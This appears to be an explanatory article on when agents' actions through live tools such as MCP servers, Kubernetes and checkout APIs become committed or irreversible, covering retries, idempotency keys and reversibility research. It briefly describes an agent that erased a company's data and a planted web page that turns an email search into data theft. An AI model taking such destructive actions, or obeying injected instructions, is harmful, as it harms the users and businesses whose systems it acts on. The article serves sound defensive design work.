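# Committed side effects of language-model agents acting through live tools

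## What happens when an agent acts through a live tool?

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. In each round, the model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. Anthropic distinguishes an agent from a fixed script because the model itself decides how to achieve what the user wants. The agent acts through tools, which are functions that let it read or change something outside itself, such as a database, a calendar or a shop's checkout. A side effect is any change an action makes outside the agent's context (the text the model has in front of it). A side effect is committed once it becomes durable or visible to others, because the software running the agent can then no longer simply discard it.

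Before language models had tools, the model listed the steps and the user carried them out one by one (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). This was slow, but a person made every change. In 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, which let a model request an outside operation in a structured form. Anthropic followed in late 2024 with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such requests (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*).

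The loop makes an agent hard to vet in advance. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) compares agents with ordinary cloud services, which follow paths that their programmers have already tested. An agent's model picks each step during the run, so nobody can tell beforehand how long the run will last or which operations it will include. Those operations reach external systems, where the consequences are often irreversible.

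### From text to a changed system

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old test accounts from a company's customer database. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification of how agents call tools, includes an example of a tool that could do this. The tool, `execute_sql`, runs a command on a Google cloud database and takes two arguments, a region and a query. To use it, the model writes a tool call, which is a short structured text containing the tool's name and values for both arguments. The database has not changed yet, and the model cannot change it directly.

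The runtime, the software that runs the model in a loop, receives the text. It can check that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, apply rules about which tools the agent may use, or show the request to a person and wait for approval. The specification says servers "must" validate inputs and control access, but only that there "should" always be a human who can deny a call. Whether anyone looks at the query before it runs therefore depends largely on who built the runtime and how the user has set it up.

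If the request passes, the runtime sends it to a server, the program that talks to the database. The server needs a credential, which is a key, password or token that establishes its identity and permissions. These permissions limit the damage a bad query can do. A query can't change the data if the credential is read-only, but with full write access, one mistake in the query's condition can empty the table. The database doesn't receive the user's request or the model's reasoning, and it accepts any query the credential allows.

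The server then reports back in text, perhaps with the number of rows it deleted, and the runtime adds that text to the model's context. This is the model's only evidence of what happened. Servers can flag a failure, such as a departure date in the past, so that the model can correct the call and try again. But a success message contains only what the server's programmer chose to include, so an agent that needs to know more has to make another call to check.

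A server may also respond to a call with a question for the user. The client then resends the call with the answer attached. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says this can be used to confirm the cost of a new project before the tool creates it, or to confirm a query that would delete data.

The request is a proposal until the server executes it by running the query. The side effect is whatever changes as a result, which can be more or less than the request suggests. A query whose condition matches no rows executes successfully but deletes nothing. A query that deletes forty test accounts may also add a log entry, slow the company's website for a minute, and delete every order linked to those accounts if the database's designer set it up that way. All of these changes are side effects, although the task required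 only the deletion of the accounts. Many effects that the task doesn't require are harmless, like the log entry, while a required effect can do real damage if the user was wrong about which accounts were tests.

### Kubernetes, MCP servers and marketplaces

Kubernetes is software that runs applications on a group of machines called a cluster. Its API server stores requests and notifies other components but, as LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains, does not decide what should run. To run a program, an agent sends the API server a description of what should exist, the desired state, and processes called controllers work to bring the cluster to that state. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which keeps acting to bring the actual temperature closer to the set temperature. If the agent creates a Job (a task that should run and then stop),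 the Job controller tells the API server to create Pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs, and other components place the Pods on machines and start them. According to Kubernetes' *Resources + Controllers Overview*, controllers act after the cluster has stored the object, so the agent may read a success message before any program has started. Controllers can also reverse an agent's change. If the agent deletes one Pod from a Deployment, an object that declares how many copies should run, a controller creates a replacement. Other controllers act outside the cluster, for instance by requesting more machines from a cloud provider, so a small edit to a stored record can increase the cloud bill.

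An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, and the client is the part of the agent's application that communicates with it. The client first requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The model chooses from this list. The protocol specifies the format of the messages but not what system the tool connects to, which may be a weather service, a payroll system or a Kubernetes cluster. The list can vary with the credential, so a caller with narrow permissions may see fewer tools. A server can also keep state between calls. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a shopping basket, where one call creates the basket and returns an identifier that the model has to repeat in the next call to add an item. If the agent never returns, the basket stays on the server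 until it expires.

A marketplace API lets software search for goods, receive offers, place orders and pay. Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard from Google, Shopify and other companies, covers a purchase from catalogue search through cart, checkout and delivery to a possible refund. *Getting started for Sellers*, the guide to another standard called Agentic Commerce Protocol, defines calls to create, retrieve, update, complete and cancel a checkout. On a "complete" call, the seller takes payment through a payment provider and creates the order. The credential used here can permit far less than a database password does. Stripe, a payment company, describes a token that the agent limits to one amount and one seller.

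A purchase through a marketplace API involves a seller as well as the user and the agent's developer. The seller sets aside stock, packs a parcel and, under both standards, remains the merchant of record, the party responsible for the sale. Sellers fill the order with no way of knowing what the user told the agent. Even an unfinished purchase can affect other people. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, cancelling a checkout session releases any stock the seller has reserved for it, so an agent that abandons sessions without cancelling them could keep goods from other buyers for a while.

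These systems differ in when it becomes too late to prevent the effect, and the agent's transcript may not show when that happens.

### Live tools, emulated tools and sandbox copies

A live tool acts on a system that people use or pay for. Researchers often test agents on something safer, such as an emulated tool, which returns plausible answers with no such system behind it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) emulates a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Agents for both sides search, exchange messages, make offers and pay through one interface. A payment returns a transaction number, as a real shop's system might, but the customers and businesses are synthetic and no money moves.

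A sandbox copy is real software with disposable contents. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a simulated software company with its own installations of GitLab (where programmers keep code), the chat program RocketChat and two other services, so an agent that wrecks the code there damages only a copy. The benchmark also includes Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where agents create, alter and delete resources in an actual subscription. Very little was at risk, because the tasks use the cheapest resources and a script sets up and tears down each environment. The researchers spent less than a dollar of Azure credit while developing the tasks. Azure was still a live tool, though agents used it through a set of MCP tools, just as they used the GitLab copy.

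Payment companies build in this resemblance so that developers can rehearse. Adyen publishes two addresses for its agent checkout, which differ only in the word "test" or "live". A developer can try out a purchase at the test address and then switch to the live one. If somebody leaves the live address in the settings during a test, the test makes a real purchase. The model may be unable to detect the mistake, because such an address is often in the server's configuration and not in the model's input.

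A test copy of a system can also be connected to live services. If someone clones a customer database and the program that emails payment reminders, but the clone still uses the real mail service, the reminders go to real customers. A test cluster will rent real machines if its controllers hold a working cloud credential. A developer's report that an operation was harmless in a test applies to another system only to the extent that its data, credentials and connections match those of the test.

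### Write access, and tools that look alike

All of this matters much more because agents plainly use tools that change things, not only tools that read them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools, has a category for tools that act, alongside those for perception and reasoning. Its list of risks includes agents that modify their environments in ways the user did not intend. The PocketOS deletion, in which an agent erased a company's data, is an example. The MCP project reported in July 2026 that its main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated builds fetch the same code repeatedly, and they do not show how many agents hold credentials that can write to production systems, the ones a business runs on. No published count of those agents seems to exist.

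Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions between people and agents. Darwin AI, a vendor that summarised the study, reports that 80% of actions came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. These figures are second-hand and probably best taken as rough. They are reassuring about the typical action, but at that rate about eight in every thousand actions could not be undone.

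To the model, those eight look much like the others, since every call consists of a tool name and some arguments. `execute_sql` can read a table or destroy it, depending on a few words in the query. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues' benchmark has more than 18,000 tools, almost 17,000 of them for Azure, and some with similar names have completely different purposes, such as `send_msg_to_room` and `send_msg_to_individual`. A complaint about a colleague might be fine to send to one person but do serious harm if posted to a room. When agents had to find tools for themselves, they went through a gateway with just two functions, one to search for a tool and one to invoke it, so they used the same function to add a tag to a resource as to delete the resource.

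An MCP server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and a client can skip or require confirmation accordingly. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the limits of these labels in a blog post. Many servers omit the labels, in which case the specification assumes the tool may be destructive, but clients vary in how strictly they follow that default. A dishonest server can also label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, so clients must not rely on labels from servers they have no reason to trust.

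Even an accurate label describes only one tool at a time. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless in a session where the agent can do nothing else. If the agent also has a tool that sends data out and reads a web page containing an attacker's instructions, the same search can become the first step in stealing data.

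## When does a side effect count as committed?

A program can group several database changes into a transaction, and until the transaction commits, the database can drop all of them without a trace. An agent's task rarely stays inside one database. Booking a trip may involve a hotel's reservation system, a bank and an email server, and no single program can drop the changes in all of them. Three 2026 papers on control systems for agents give different definitions of commit for such tasks.

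### Three definitions of commit

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that holds back an agent's effects until it has checked the task as a whole. The paper defines an effect as committed when it becomes durable or externally visible and the runtime can no longer roll it back automatically. A change to a local file commits when the runtime copies it from a private working copy into the user's real folder. An external effect commits when the runtime sends it to a service, a person or an API. A draft in the private copy hasn't committed, even if it is on disk and would survive a restart, because the runtime can still delete it before anyone sees it.

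The definition includes a time because permission can change during a run, so an effect that was allowed when requested may not be allowed when it commits. A run breaks the rules if commit(*s*, *t*) is true and Allowed(*s*, *C<sub>t</sub>*) is false, where *s* is an effect and *C<sub>t</sub>* stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time *t*.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines the commit boundary slightly differently, as "the last point where the system can withhold" the effect. In CommitGate, the paper's system for checking authorisation just before an effect happens, that point is in the sink. The sink is the component that makes the effect durable, such as a ticketing service that writes a ticket's new status. It checks the authorisation and makes the change in one indivisible step.

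These two definitions usually place the commit at nearly the same moment, but not when a service waits before it acts. Some email providers, for example, hold outgoing mail for thirty seconds so that the sender can cancel it. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the email commits when the runtime hands it to the provider. But the provider can still withhold it, so if "the system" includes the provider, the last chance to stop the email comes up to thirty seconds later.

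*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) observes that the software coordinating an agent's steps commonly treats a tool's effect as final once the tool returns. In the paper's runtime, also called Atomix, "commit" means a later step, in which the runtime releases the effects it held back and accepts as final the reversible ones it had already let through. An effect can therefore happen, and be visible to the service provider, before it commits.

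The definitions differ on whether a refundable booking commits. Suppose an agent books a hotel room and the hotel confirms it at once. The agent then finds that it can't get a flight, so it cancels the room. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the booking and the cancellation are both committed effects. (Cordon would have tried to hold the booking back, but the definition also applies to agents that run without it.) Both are also committed under Santos-Grueiro's definition, because the hotel's system could have refused each request up until recording it. In Atomix the booking never commits. The task aborts, and the cancellation compensates for an effect that the runtime never accepted as final. If the hotel charges a cancellation fee, Atomix reports the fee as unresolved.

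But the room was unavailable from 10:00 to 10:05, and a traveller who looked at 10:03 may have found the hotel full. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their runtime cannot hide such an effect from outsiders, which they describe as a trade-off of working with unmodified services. For anyone asking how an agent has affected other people, the booking committed at 10:00. Atomix's "commit" is better called settlement, because it is when the choice of which workflow effects to keep becomes final.

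A system can also commit to an effect slightly before the effect happens. In the design described in *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026), agents only make proposals, and a central service decides on them. When the service accepts a proposal, it records the decision and puts a command in an outbox, a queue of approved effects waiting to be sent. A later policy change doesn't cancel that command. Someone has to make a new decision to stop it in the short time before the dispatcher sends it.

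### Kubernetes: accepted is not done

When an agent asks Kubernetes to create or change an object, the API server authenticates the caller and checks that it is authorised to perform that operation on that kind of object. In the next stage, admission, the server applies the cluster's own rules to the content, for instance by adding a default memory limit or rejecting a program from an unapproved source. If the request passes, the server writes the object to etcd, the cluster's database, and reports success.

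The write to etcd is the commit point for the record. The API server can refuse the request before then and leave no object behind. Once the write happens, every controller that watches this kind of object can see the change and act on it. Kubernetes offers a server-side dry run, which puts a request through the same checks but skips the write. However, admission can involve outside programs that make their own changes. If one of them reserves a network address in a separate system and a later check rejects the request, the reservation remains until somebody removes it.

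Controllers can't always carry out what a stored record specifies. Suppose an agent creates a Deployment with three copies of a web shop but misspells the program's name. The API server correctly reports that it has created the Deployment, but no copy starts. With the right name, the copies start seconds or minutes later. If the agent also requests a public address, a controller may rent a load balancer (a machine or service that spreads traffic) from the cloud provider, and billing starts then. One request can therefore lead to several effects that commit at different times. The agent might prevent the later ones by deleting the record quickly, but it can't count on this because controllers often react within a second.

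A finalizer is a marker on a Kubernetes object that delays the object's removal until some cleanup is done. When an agent deletes an object that has one, the API server accepts the request and writes a deletion time on the object, but the object stays in the cluster in a "terminating" state. The responsible controller does its cleanup, such as deleting a disk at the cloud provider, and then removes its finalizer. The object disappears once no finalizers remain, which can take days if the controller is broken.

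An agent that lists the objects in the meantime will still find the deleted one and may conclude that the deletion failed. Kubernetes has no operation for withdrawing a deletion once the deletion time is set, so the decision to delete has committed even though the deletion isn't finished. If the agent removes the finalizer by hand to get rid of a stuck object, the record vanishes, but the disk may stay at the cloud provider and keep costing money, with nothing in the cluster that refers to it.

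### MCP: what a cancellation guarantees

The Model Context Protocol carries a call to a server, but the effect usually commits in another service behind that server. The protocol has no message to report that an effect has committed. Since the July 2026 revision, every result has had a type, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists "complete" as the type for ordinary results. "Complete" means only that the server needs no further input for the call.

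A client can try to stop a call that is still in progress. If the server runs as a local process connected through standard input and output, the client sends a cancellation message with the number of the request. Over the web, the client closes the response stream, and Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat this as a cancellation. The server cannot tell whether the user pressed "stop" or the connection dropped, and both count as cancellation.

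Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) provides only weak guarantees. The server "should" stop work as soon as practical, which in a specification is a strong recommendation, not a requirement. It may ignore the cancellation message if the work is already finished or the request can't be cancelled, and the message may arrive after the work is complete. The rules don't require the server to undo what it has already done. If a tool has sent 100 of 200 emails when the server receives the message, a server that follows the rules can stop there and leave those 100 emails sent.

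Timeouts work the same way. The specification recommends that clients set a time limit for every request, then cancel the request and stop waiting when the limit runs out. A client may restart the clock when the server reports progress, but should still enforce a maximum wait. The client therefore can't tell from a timeout whether the effect happened.

The cancellation rules can keep a client from learning that a side effect was committed. Over the web, a server must not send any further messages about a cancelled request. On a local connection, a response may still arrive, but the client should ignore it. So if an order goes through just as the client cancels the request, either the server never sends the order number or the client discards it.

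Earlier versions of the protocol let a client reconnect to a broken stream and collect the messages it had missed. The July 2026 revision removed this feature because, according to a Model Context Protocol design document, it required a server to remember each request across connection failures, which conflicts with the aim of letting any machine handle any request. Work that has to survive a lost connection must use tasks, an optional extension in which the server returns an identifier and the client asks for the result later. For an ordinary call, a broken stream loses the request, and the client must reissue it under a new number.

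### Orders and payments

A purchase has several commit points, and people tend to notice only the last of them. With a card payment and a physical product, the usual sequence is this:

| Stage | What has changed | How to stop the purchase now |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | The seller may have reserved stock | Cancel the checkout or let it expire |
| Authorisation | The buyer's bank has set the money aside | The seller releases the authorisation |
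| Capture | The seller has claimed the money | The seller pays a refund |
| Shipment | A carrier has the parcel | The buyer sends the goods back |

Authorisation already affects the buyer, who can't spend the reserved money on anything else, even though the seller hasn't received it. Many sellers capture the payment only when they ship, while others capture it immediately. A download or gift code may be delivered almost as soon as it is ordered.

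Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the "complete" call is the commit point from the agent's side because it is the last step the agent's runtime can withhold. After that, the seller controls what happens. A request to cancel before shipment may succeed, but the seller can refuse it or act too slowly.

The earlier definitions also differ on when a refundable purchase commits. Atomix would normally class it as reversible at a cost and let it through at once, so it would settle only when the whole task did. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the purchase commits when the runtime sends the order.

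### When the effect happens and the reply is lost

Suppose an agent sends an order and receives no reply. The request may never have reached the seller, the seller may still be processing it, or the seller may have taken the payment and created the order before the connection failed. The agent can't tell which of these happened. Engineers call this an unknown outcome. A longer timeout makes it rarer but can't eliminate it, because the connection can always fail after the order is created and before the reply arrives.

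In their tests, Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish calls that fail before the tool runs from calls that fail after the effect but before the return. This distinction is useful because retrying is correct if the tool never ran, but can repeat the effect if it has already happened. They also simulate duplicate deliveries, timeouts and failures during the undo step.

Agents often retry actions. tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog on software engineering, describes how retries accumulate across layers that don't coordinate with each other. The program that makes web requests retries when a connection fails, the agent framework retries a tool call that returned an error, and the coordinating software may repeat the whole step. If each of these makes up to three attempts, one order can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. The model may also read the error message and call the tool again, which no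 retry setting controls.

Some repeated calls are deliberate, such as the one that sends a user's answer back to an MCP server. If the server charges the user's card before requesting the delivery address, the repeated call could charge it again.

### A retried order, with and without a key

An idempotent operation has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. Setting the quantity in a basket to seven is idempotent, but adding one to the quantity is not. Munjal, in slides for an MCP developer conference, recommends making tools idempotent where possible. Ordering a kettle is hard to make idempotent because a customer may want two kettles, and the second order would look exactly like a retry of the first.

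Suppose an agent is buying a €40 kettle for a user. The agent's runtime sends the order, and the seller takes the payment and creates order 1001, but the reply gets lost. After thirty seconds the runtime sends the same order again, and the seller, who has no way to recognise it as a repeat, creates order 1002. The agent reads one success message and tells the user that it has bought a kettle, although the user has paid €80 and two kettles are on the way.

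An idempotency key prevents this. The runtime generates a unique value, say K7, before the first attempt and sends it with the order. The seller creates order 1001 and stores K7 with the result. When the second request arrives with K7, the seller returns the stored result for order 1001 instead of creating another order, so the user pays €40. If the user does want a second kettle, the runtime sends a new key.

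The seller has to store the key and the effect in one transaction, as Munjal's slides recommend. If the seller's program creates the order and crashes before storing the key, the retry creates a second order. If it stores the key and crashes before creating the order, the retry may report success even though no order exists. Payment makes this harder because a separate company moves the money, so no single database transaction covers both the order and the payment. The seller usually has to pass a key to the payment company as well. The seller also needs rules for a second request that arrives while the first is still running and for a key that is reused with different contents.

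On the agent's side, each purchase must keep the same key across tool calls. If the runtime makes a new key for every call, it protects against retries by the network software, but when the model calls the tool again for the same purchase, the seller receives a new key and creates a second order. Salas gives each attempt a new identifier and the effect a separate one that stays the same throughout. When the central service receives the effect's identifier again, it returns its earlier decision. He limits the guarantee to effects that go through the service, because an outside system that ignores the identifier can still act twice.

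The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard field for an idempotency key. A server can mark a tool as idempotent, and Model Context Protocol suggests that a client that trusts the server can then safely retry the tool after a failure. Without the mark, a client should assume that the tool is not idempotent. In March 2026 a developer proposed adding a key in *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026), a draft change to one of the protocol's software development kits. A maintainer closed it the same day because the specification didn't contain the field, and noted that the project had postponed the question and that nobody had yet filed a formal proposal. The changes listed for the July 2026 revision don't include a key either. The request ID can't serve as the key, because a client that retries a lost call must use a new ID. Individual tools can still take a key as an ordinary argument, so protection depends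 on the tool's developer.

Without a key, the safest course is to check for the effect before trying again. An agent could fetch the list of recent orders and search for the kettle. This can confirm that the order went through, but it can't prove that the order failed, because the seller may still be processing it. Cordon resends an effect only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete, and otherwise leaves the case for audit or compensation.

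### Messages, secrets and reads

Most of the effects discussed so far leave a record that somebody could change back, such as an order or a Deployment. A sent message also leaves a record, but deleting the sender's copy doesn't change what the recipient has read. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong company, nobody can restore the earlier state, because the change is in what other people know.

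A side effect such as sending an email should count as committed at dispatch. The recipient may not open the email for a week, or ever, but the sender usually can't find out and can't rely on getting it back. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee doesn't cover information an agent has already disclosed, and he notes that a system meant to control disclosure has to check at dispatch.

Salas argues that a read can also be an effect, even when the tool is labelled "read-only", if the request discloses protected data to somebody who shouldn't have it and nobody can undo the disclosure. For example, an agent researching a confidential takeover might type the target company's name into a public search engine. The agent hasn't deliberately changed any record, but the search company now has the name and probably a log of who searched for it.

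MCP's read-only label doesn't cover disclosure. A separate open-world label marks tools that interact with outside parties, so a web search can have both labels. A client that skips confirmation for every read-only tool would therefore run the takeover search without confirmation.

Other reads change the system they read from. Opening an email may mark it as read, so that a colleague who shares the inbox overlooks it. A cloud database may charge for each query, and some links that reveal a password work only once. If the model runs on the user's own machine, reading a secret into its context discloses nothing to outsiders, and the read alone has no side effect that matters. If another company runs the model, the runtime sends the secret to that company with the next request. Whether this is harmful depends on the user's agreement with the company, but the disclosure is committed before the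 agent takes any further action.

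## Which committed effects can be undone?

An agent can undo many committed effects, at least partly, but nobody can take back a secret that has reached another company. An agent that puts the wrong label on a Kubernetes object can remove the label, and one that books the wrong hotel room can cancel the booking, perhaps for a fee. That fee is residue, which means anything that remains changed after an attempt to undo an effect. Three papers from 2026 sort agents' actions by how far they can be undone, and they disagree even about how to classify sending an email.

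### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies what happens when users change their minds while an agent is still working. The agent can always drop the latest part of its context and continue from an earlier point, but it can't always undo its changes to the outside world.

The paper sorts actions into four classes. Some actions change nothing outside the agent, so there is nothing to undo. A reversible action *a* has an inverse *a*⁻¹, and carrying out *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world exactly as it was. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can bring the world into a state that is acceptable under the user's new request. An irreversible action has no such remedy, or only one at a prohibitive cost. (The paper's name for the no-change class is "idempotent", which is a little confusing, because setting a basket's quantity to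 seven is idempotent but does change the basket.)

With ordinary settings, the classes might apply like this:

| Class | Kubernetes | MCP tool | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | List the Pods in a cluster | Read a file | Search the catalogue |
| Reversible | Add a label to an object, then remove it | Create a file, then delete it | Add an item to a basket, then remove it |
| Compensable | Delete a web shop's Deployment, then recreate it from a saved copy | Email the wrong figures, then send a correction | Order a kettle, then cancel for a fee |
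| Irreversible | Delete a disk that has no backup | Delete database rows that have no backup | Make a payment that settles for good |

Compensation comes from database research. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described sagas, long transactions split into steps, each paired with a step that offsets it if the transaction has to stop. A compensation is a new action with effects of its own. Recreating the Deployment brings the shop back, but customers couldn't buy anything while it was down. Software such as Atomix can run compensations automatically, but somebody still has to judge whether the result is good enough. Zhai and colleagues use the user's request as the standard. If an agent emails everyone's salary to the whole company, a correction may meet that standard and still leave the staff dissatisfied.

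Penalties for side effects go back to earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and colleagues formalised the idea by reducing an agent's reward when its actions prevent it from reaching states it could otherwise have reached.

### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues also propose a number for how hard a task will be to revise. The reversibility ratio of a task *T* is

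ρ(*T*) = (number of available tools that change nothing or are reversible) ÷ (number of available tools).

Anyone with the list of tools and their classes can compute this before the run starts. The paper then claims that the expected number of actions with an unavoidable cost in a trace of *n* actions is at least (1 − ρ)*n*. It gives no separate proof, and the claim doesn't hold in general.

Suppose an assistant has four tools, which search, read, draft and send. Only sending is hard to undo, so ρ is 0.75, and the formula (1 − ρ)*n* gives at least five actions that can't be fully undone in a run of 20. But an assistant that spends 19 actions on research and drafting and then sends one email has only one. If *q* is the share of actions that use a compensable or irreversible tool, the expected number is *qn*. This equals (1 − ρ)*n* when the agent uses every tool equally often, and is lower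 when the agent prefers the safer tools. Agents often read and draft a lot before they do anything that is hard to undo, so the formula will often give too high a number. It can also give one that is far too low, for example when an assistant has to send the same notice to a hundred people.

The paper's own case study doesn't fit the formula. In it, an agent plans an event with ρ = 0.25, and after nine steps the user changes an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. By the formula, at least 6.75 of those steps should be compensable or irreversible, but only one was, an emailed proposal. Those nine steps aren't a fair sample, because the researchers designed the task so that the first compensable action comes ninth. Even so, the full 15-step plan has five compensable actions and two irreversible ones, and that total of seven is well below the 11.25 that the formula requires.

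There is also no need to undo a compensable action that fits the new request. If the user changes only the menu, the venue booking can stand. The paper's main proposition includes this condition, but the formula leaves it out.

The experiments give mixed support for the ratio. Zhai and colleagues ran the model DeepSeek-V3 on three simulated tasks at four values of ρ, and a language model scored the results from 1 to 5. They compared their method, which compensates for the earliest conflicting action and then replans, with an ideal agent that knew the revised request from the start. The ideal agent led by 0.19 points at ρ = 1, where there are no compensable tools. Its lead rose to 0.77 at ρ = 0.75, then fell to 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25 as the share of compensable tools increased. (The paper's text gives a lead of 0.87 at the lowest ratio, which doesn't match its table.) This pattern may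 be a product of the test, in which each revision contradicts the first compensable action however many such tools the agent has.

The ratio might still be a useful warning about a list of tools. Predicting the harm from a change of mind during a run also requires estimating how often the agent will use each tool, which nobody knows for certain beforehand. The paper's argument that a better model can't unsend an email is more convincing. To reduce the harm from a change of mind, developers have to change the tools or the workflow, for instance by adding a way to cancel or leaving irreversible steps until last.

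### A registry of tools

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies 536 real tools from 20 MCP servers as R0 (no effect), R1 (restorable), R2 (compensable), R3 (hard to recover) or R4 (irreversible). R3 covers cases in which recovery needs another person, an outside process or an unknown amount of effort, such as regaining access to an account.

Waghmare and Sufi's standard for exact restoration is stricter than Zhai and colleagues' inverse. It requires that the earlier state was recorded in full, that the agent or whoever it acts for already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An email to an outsider fails the last test, and they class it as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored copy. That classification seems better for confidential information, but if the email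 only gave a wrong meeting time, a correction is probably enough.

Each tool gets a base class based on the broadest effect it can have. Ordered rules can then assign a lower class to calls with particular arguments, and a call that matches nothing in the registry gets R4. The rules have to be narrow because even a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, may call a function that changes data. A company can also lower the class of a file edit by saving a copy first, but if the save fails, the higher class applies.

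Waghmare and Sufi labeled 62% of the tools R0, 6% R1, 3% R2, 7% R3 and 21% R4, counting by number of tools, not calls. They drafted and audited the labels with AI assistance, and all the labels are still drafts. In the second-hand Anthropic figures, 0.8% of actions are irreversible. The two counts use different tools and definitions, but the gap is consistent with agents calling irreversible tools much less often than their share of the tools would suggest.

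The classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 checks of its rules, but the researchers derived those answers from the same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows them. To check the labels themselves, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. Sufi's ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. Still, the sample included all 31 tools that the registry calls restorable, and Sufi's rating agreed for only one of them. Reversibility depends heavily on whether an outsider might have noticed the change and on who can reverse it, so exact reversal may be rarer than the draft labels imply.

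Experiments with real tools also found a mistake in the registry, which classes `git_commit`, a tool that saves a set of changes to a code repository, as restorable by a soft reset command. The reset worked after an ordinary commit. When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge (combining two versions of the code), the reset restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had committed after the agent, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place.

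### POLAR's graded score

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a gate that looks for a way to undo an action before it lets the agent go ahead. A person whom they call the curator writes down how each tool that changes something relates to the others, using five types of relation:

| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses this one | *w* |
| The tool can reverse its own effect while a condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
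| Another tool compensates for this one, with a named loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The tool uses up something nobody can replace | 0 |
| The tool has an effect outside the system, such as a delivery | 0 |

Here *w* is the curator's confidence in the entry, above 0 and at most 1. If *w* is 0.9 and the loss from a cancellation fee is 0.1, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The gate allows scores of 0.80 or more, so the action passes. With a loss of 0.2, the score would be 0.72 and the gate would block the action. When undoing takes several steps, the overall score is the lowest score of any step, so ten steps with the same small loss score the same as one.

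Someone who cancels a flight reservation and books the same flight again gets a new reservation number, so Kang and colleagues treat rebooking as compensation rather than an exact inverse. No pair of airline tools in their test qualified as exact inverses.

The gate was tested on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Six models attempted 150 runs in each domain, with and without the gate. Average task reward rose with the gate in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. For the airline, four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest got worse. For the retailer, five of the six got worse, by up to 0.24 points.

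The retail result probably reflects how the curator classified the tools. The gate most often blocked returns, exchanges and order cancellations, because the curator had listed them as effects outside the system. But a return undoes a purchase, so the gate was blocking attempts to reverse an earlier action. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so it is unknown how many of the blocks were mistakes. The curator could also make the opposite error by recording a way to undo an action but forgetting an irreversible part of it.

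Looking for an inverse may not have helped even with the airline. A separate test limited the gate to exact inverses. The airline had none, so the gate refused almost every change, yet the gain was 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system. On these tasks, refusing to act may have been enough to raise a weak model's score.

### The same call in different settings

All of these schemes start from a list of tools, but a call that is recoverable in one place can be disastrous in another. Deleting storage in Kubernetes is an example. A program requests storage through a persistent volume claim, which Kubernetes connects to a persistent volume that represents the actual disk. As Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes* explains, the volume's reclaim policy determines what happens to the disk after someone deletes the claim.

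Under the Retain policy, Kubernetes keeps the volume and its data. The program is without its storage until an administrator removes the reference to the old claim and connects a new claim to the same volume. Under the Delete policy, Kubernetes removes both the volume and the disk behind it, and the data is lost unless there is a backup.

The agent sends the same delete request in both cases. The policy is a setting on the volume, so an agent that looks only at the claim won't find it. Agents shouldn't assume the safer setting either, because Kubernetes' *Change the Reclaim Policy of a PersistentVolume* gives Delete as the default for volumes the cluster creates on demand.

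If a Pod is still using the claim, Kubernetes accepts the deletion request but postpones the deletion until the Pod has finished with the claim. The volume's reclaim policy takes effect only once the volume is released, so an administrator who notices in time can switch the policy to Retain and save the disk, though the claim will still be deleted.

Whether a refund undoes a mistaken purchase also depends on timing. Suppose an agent orders the wrong projector for a Friday conference. A refund and a new order fix the mistake if the user notices two weeks before the conference, but if the user notices on Thursday evening, the refund returns the same amount of money and there is still no projector on Friday. The marketplace API returns the same success message in both cases. Waghmare and Sufi argue more generally that the availability of a refund doesn't show that the consequences are bounded.

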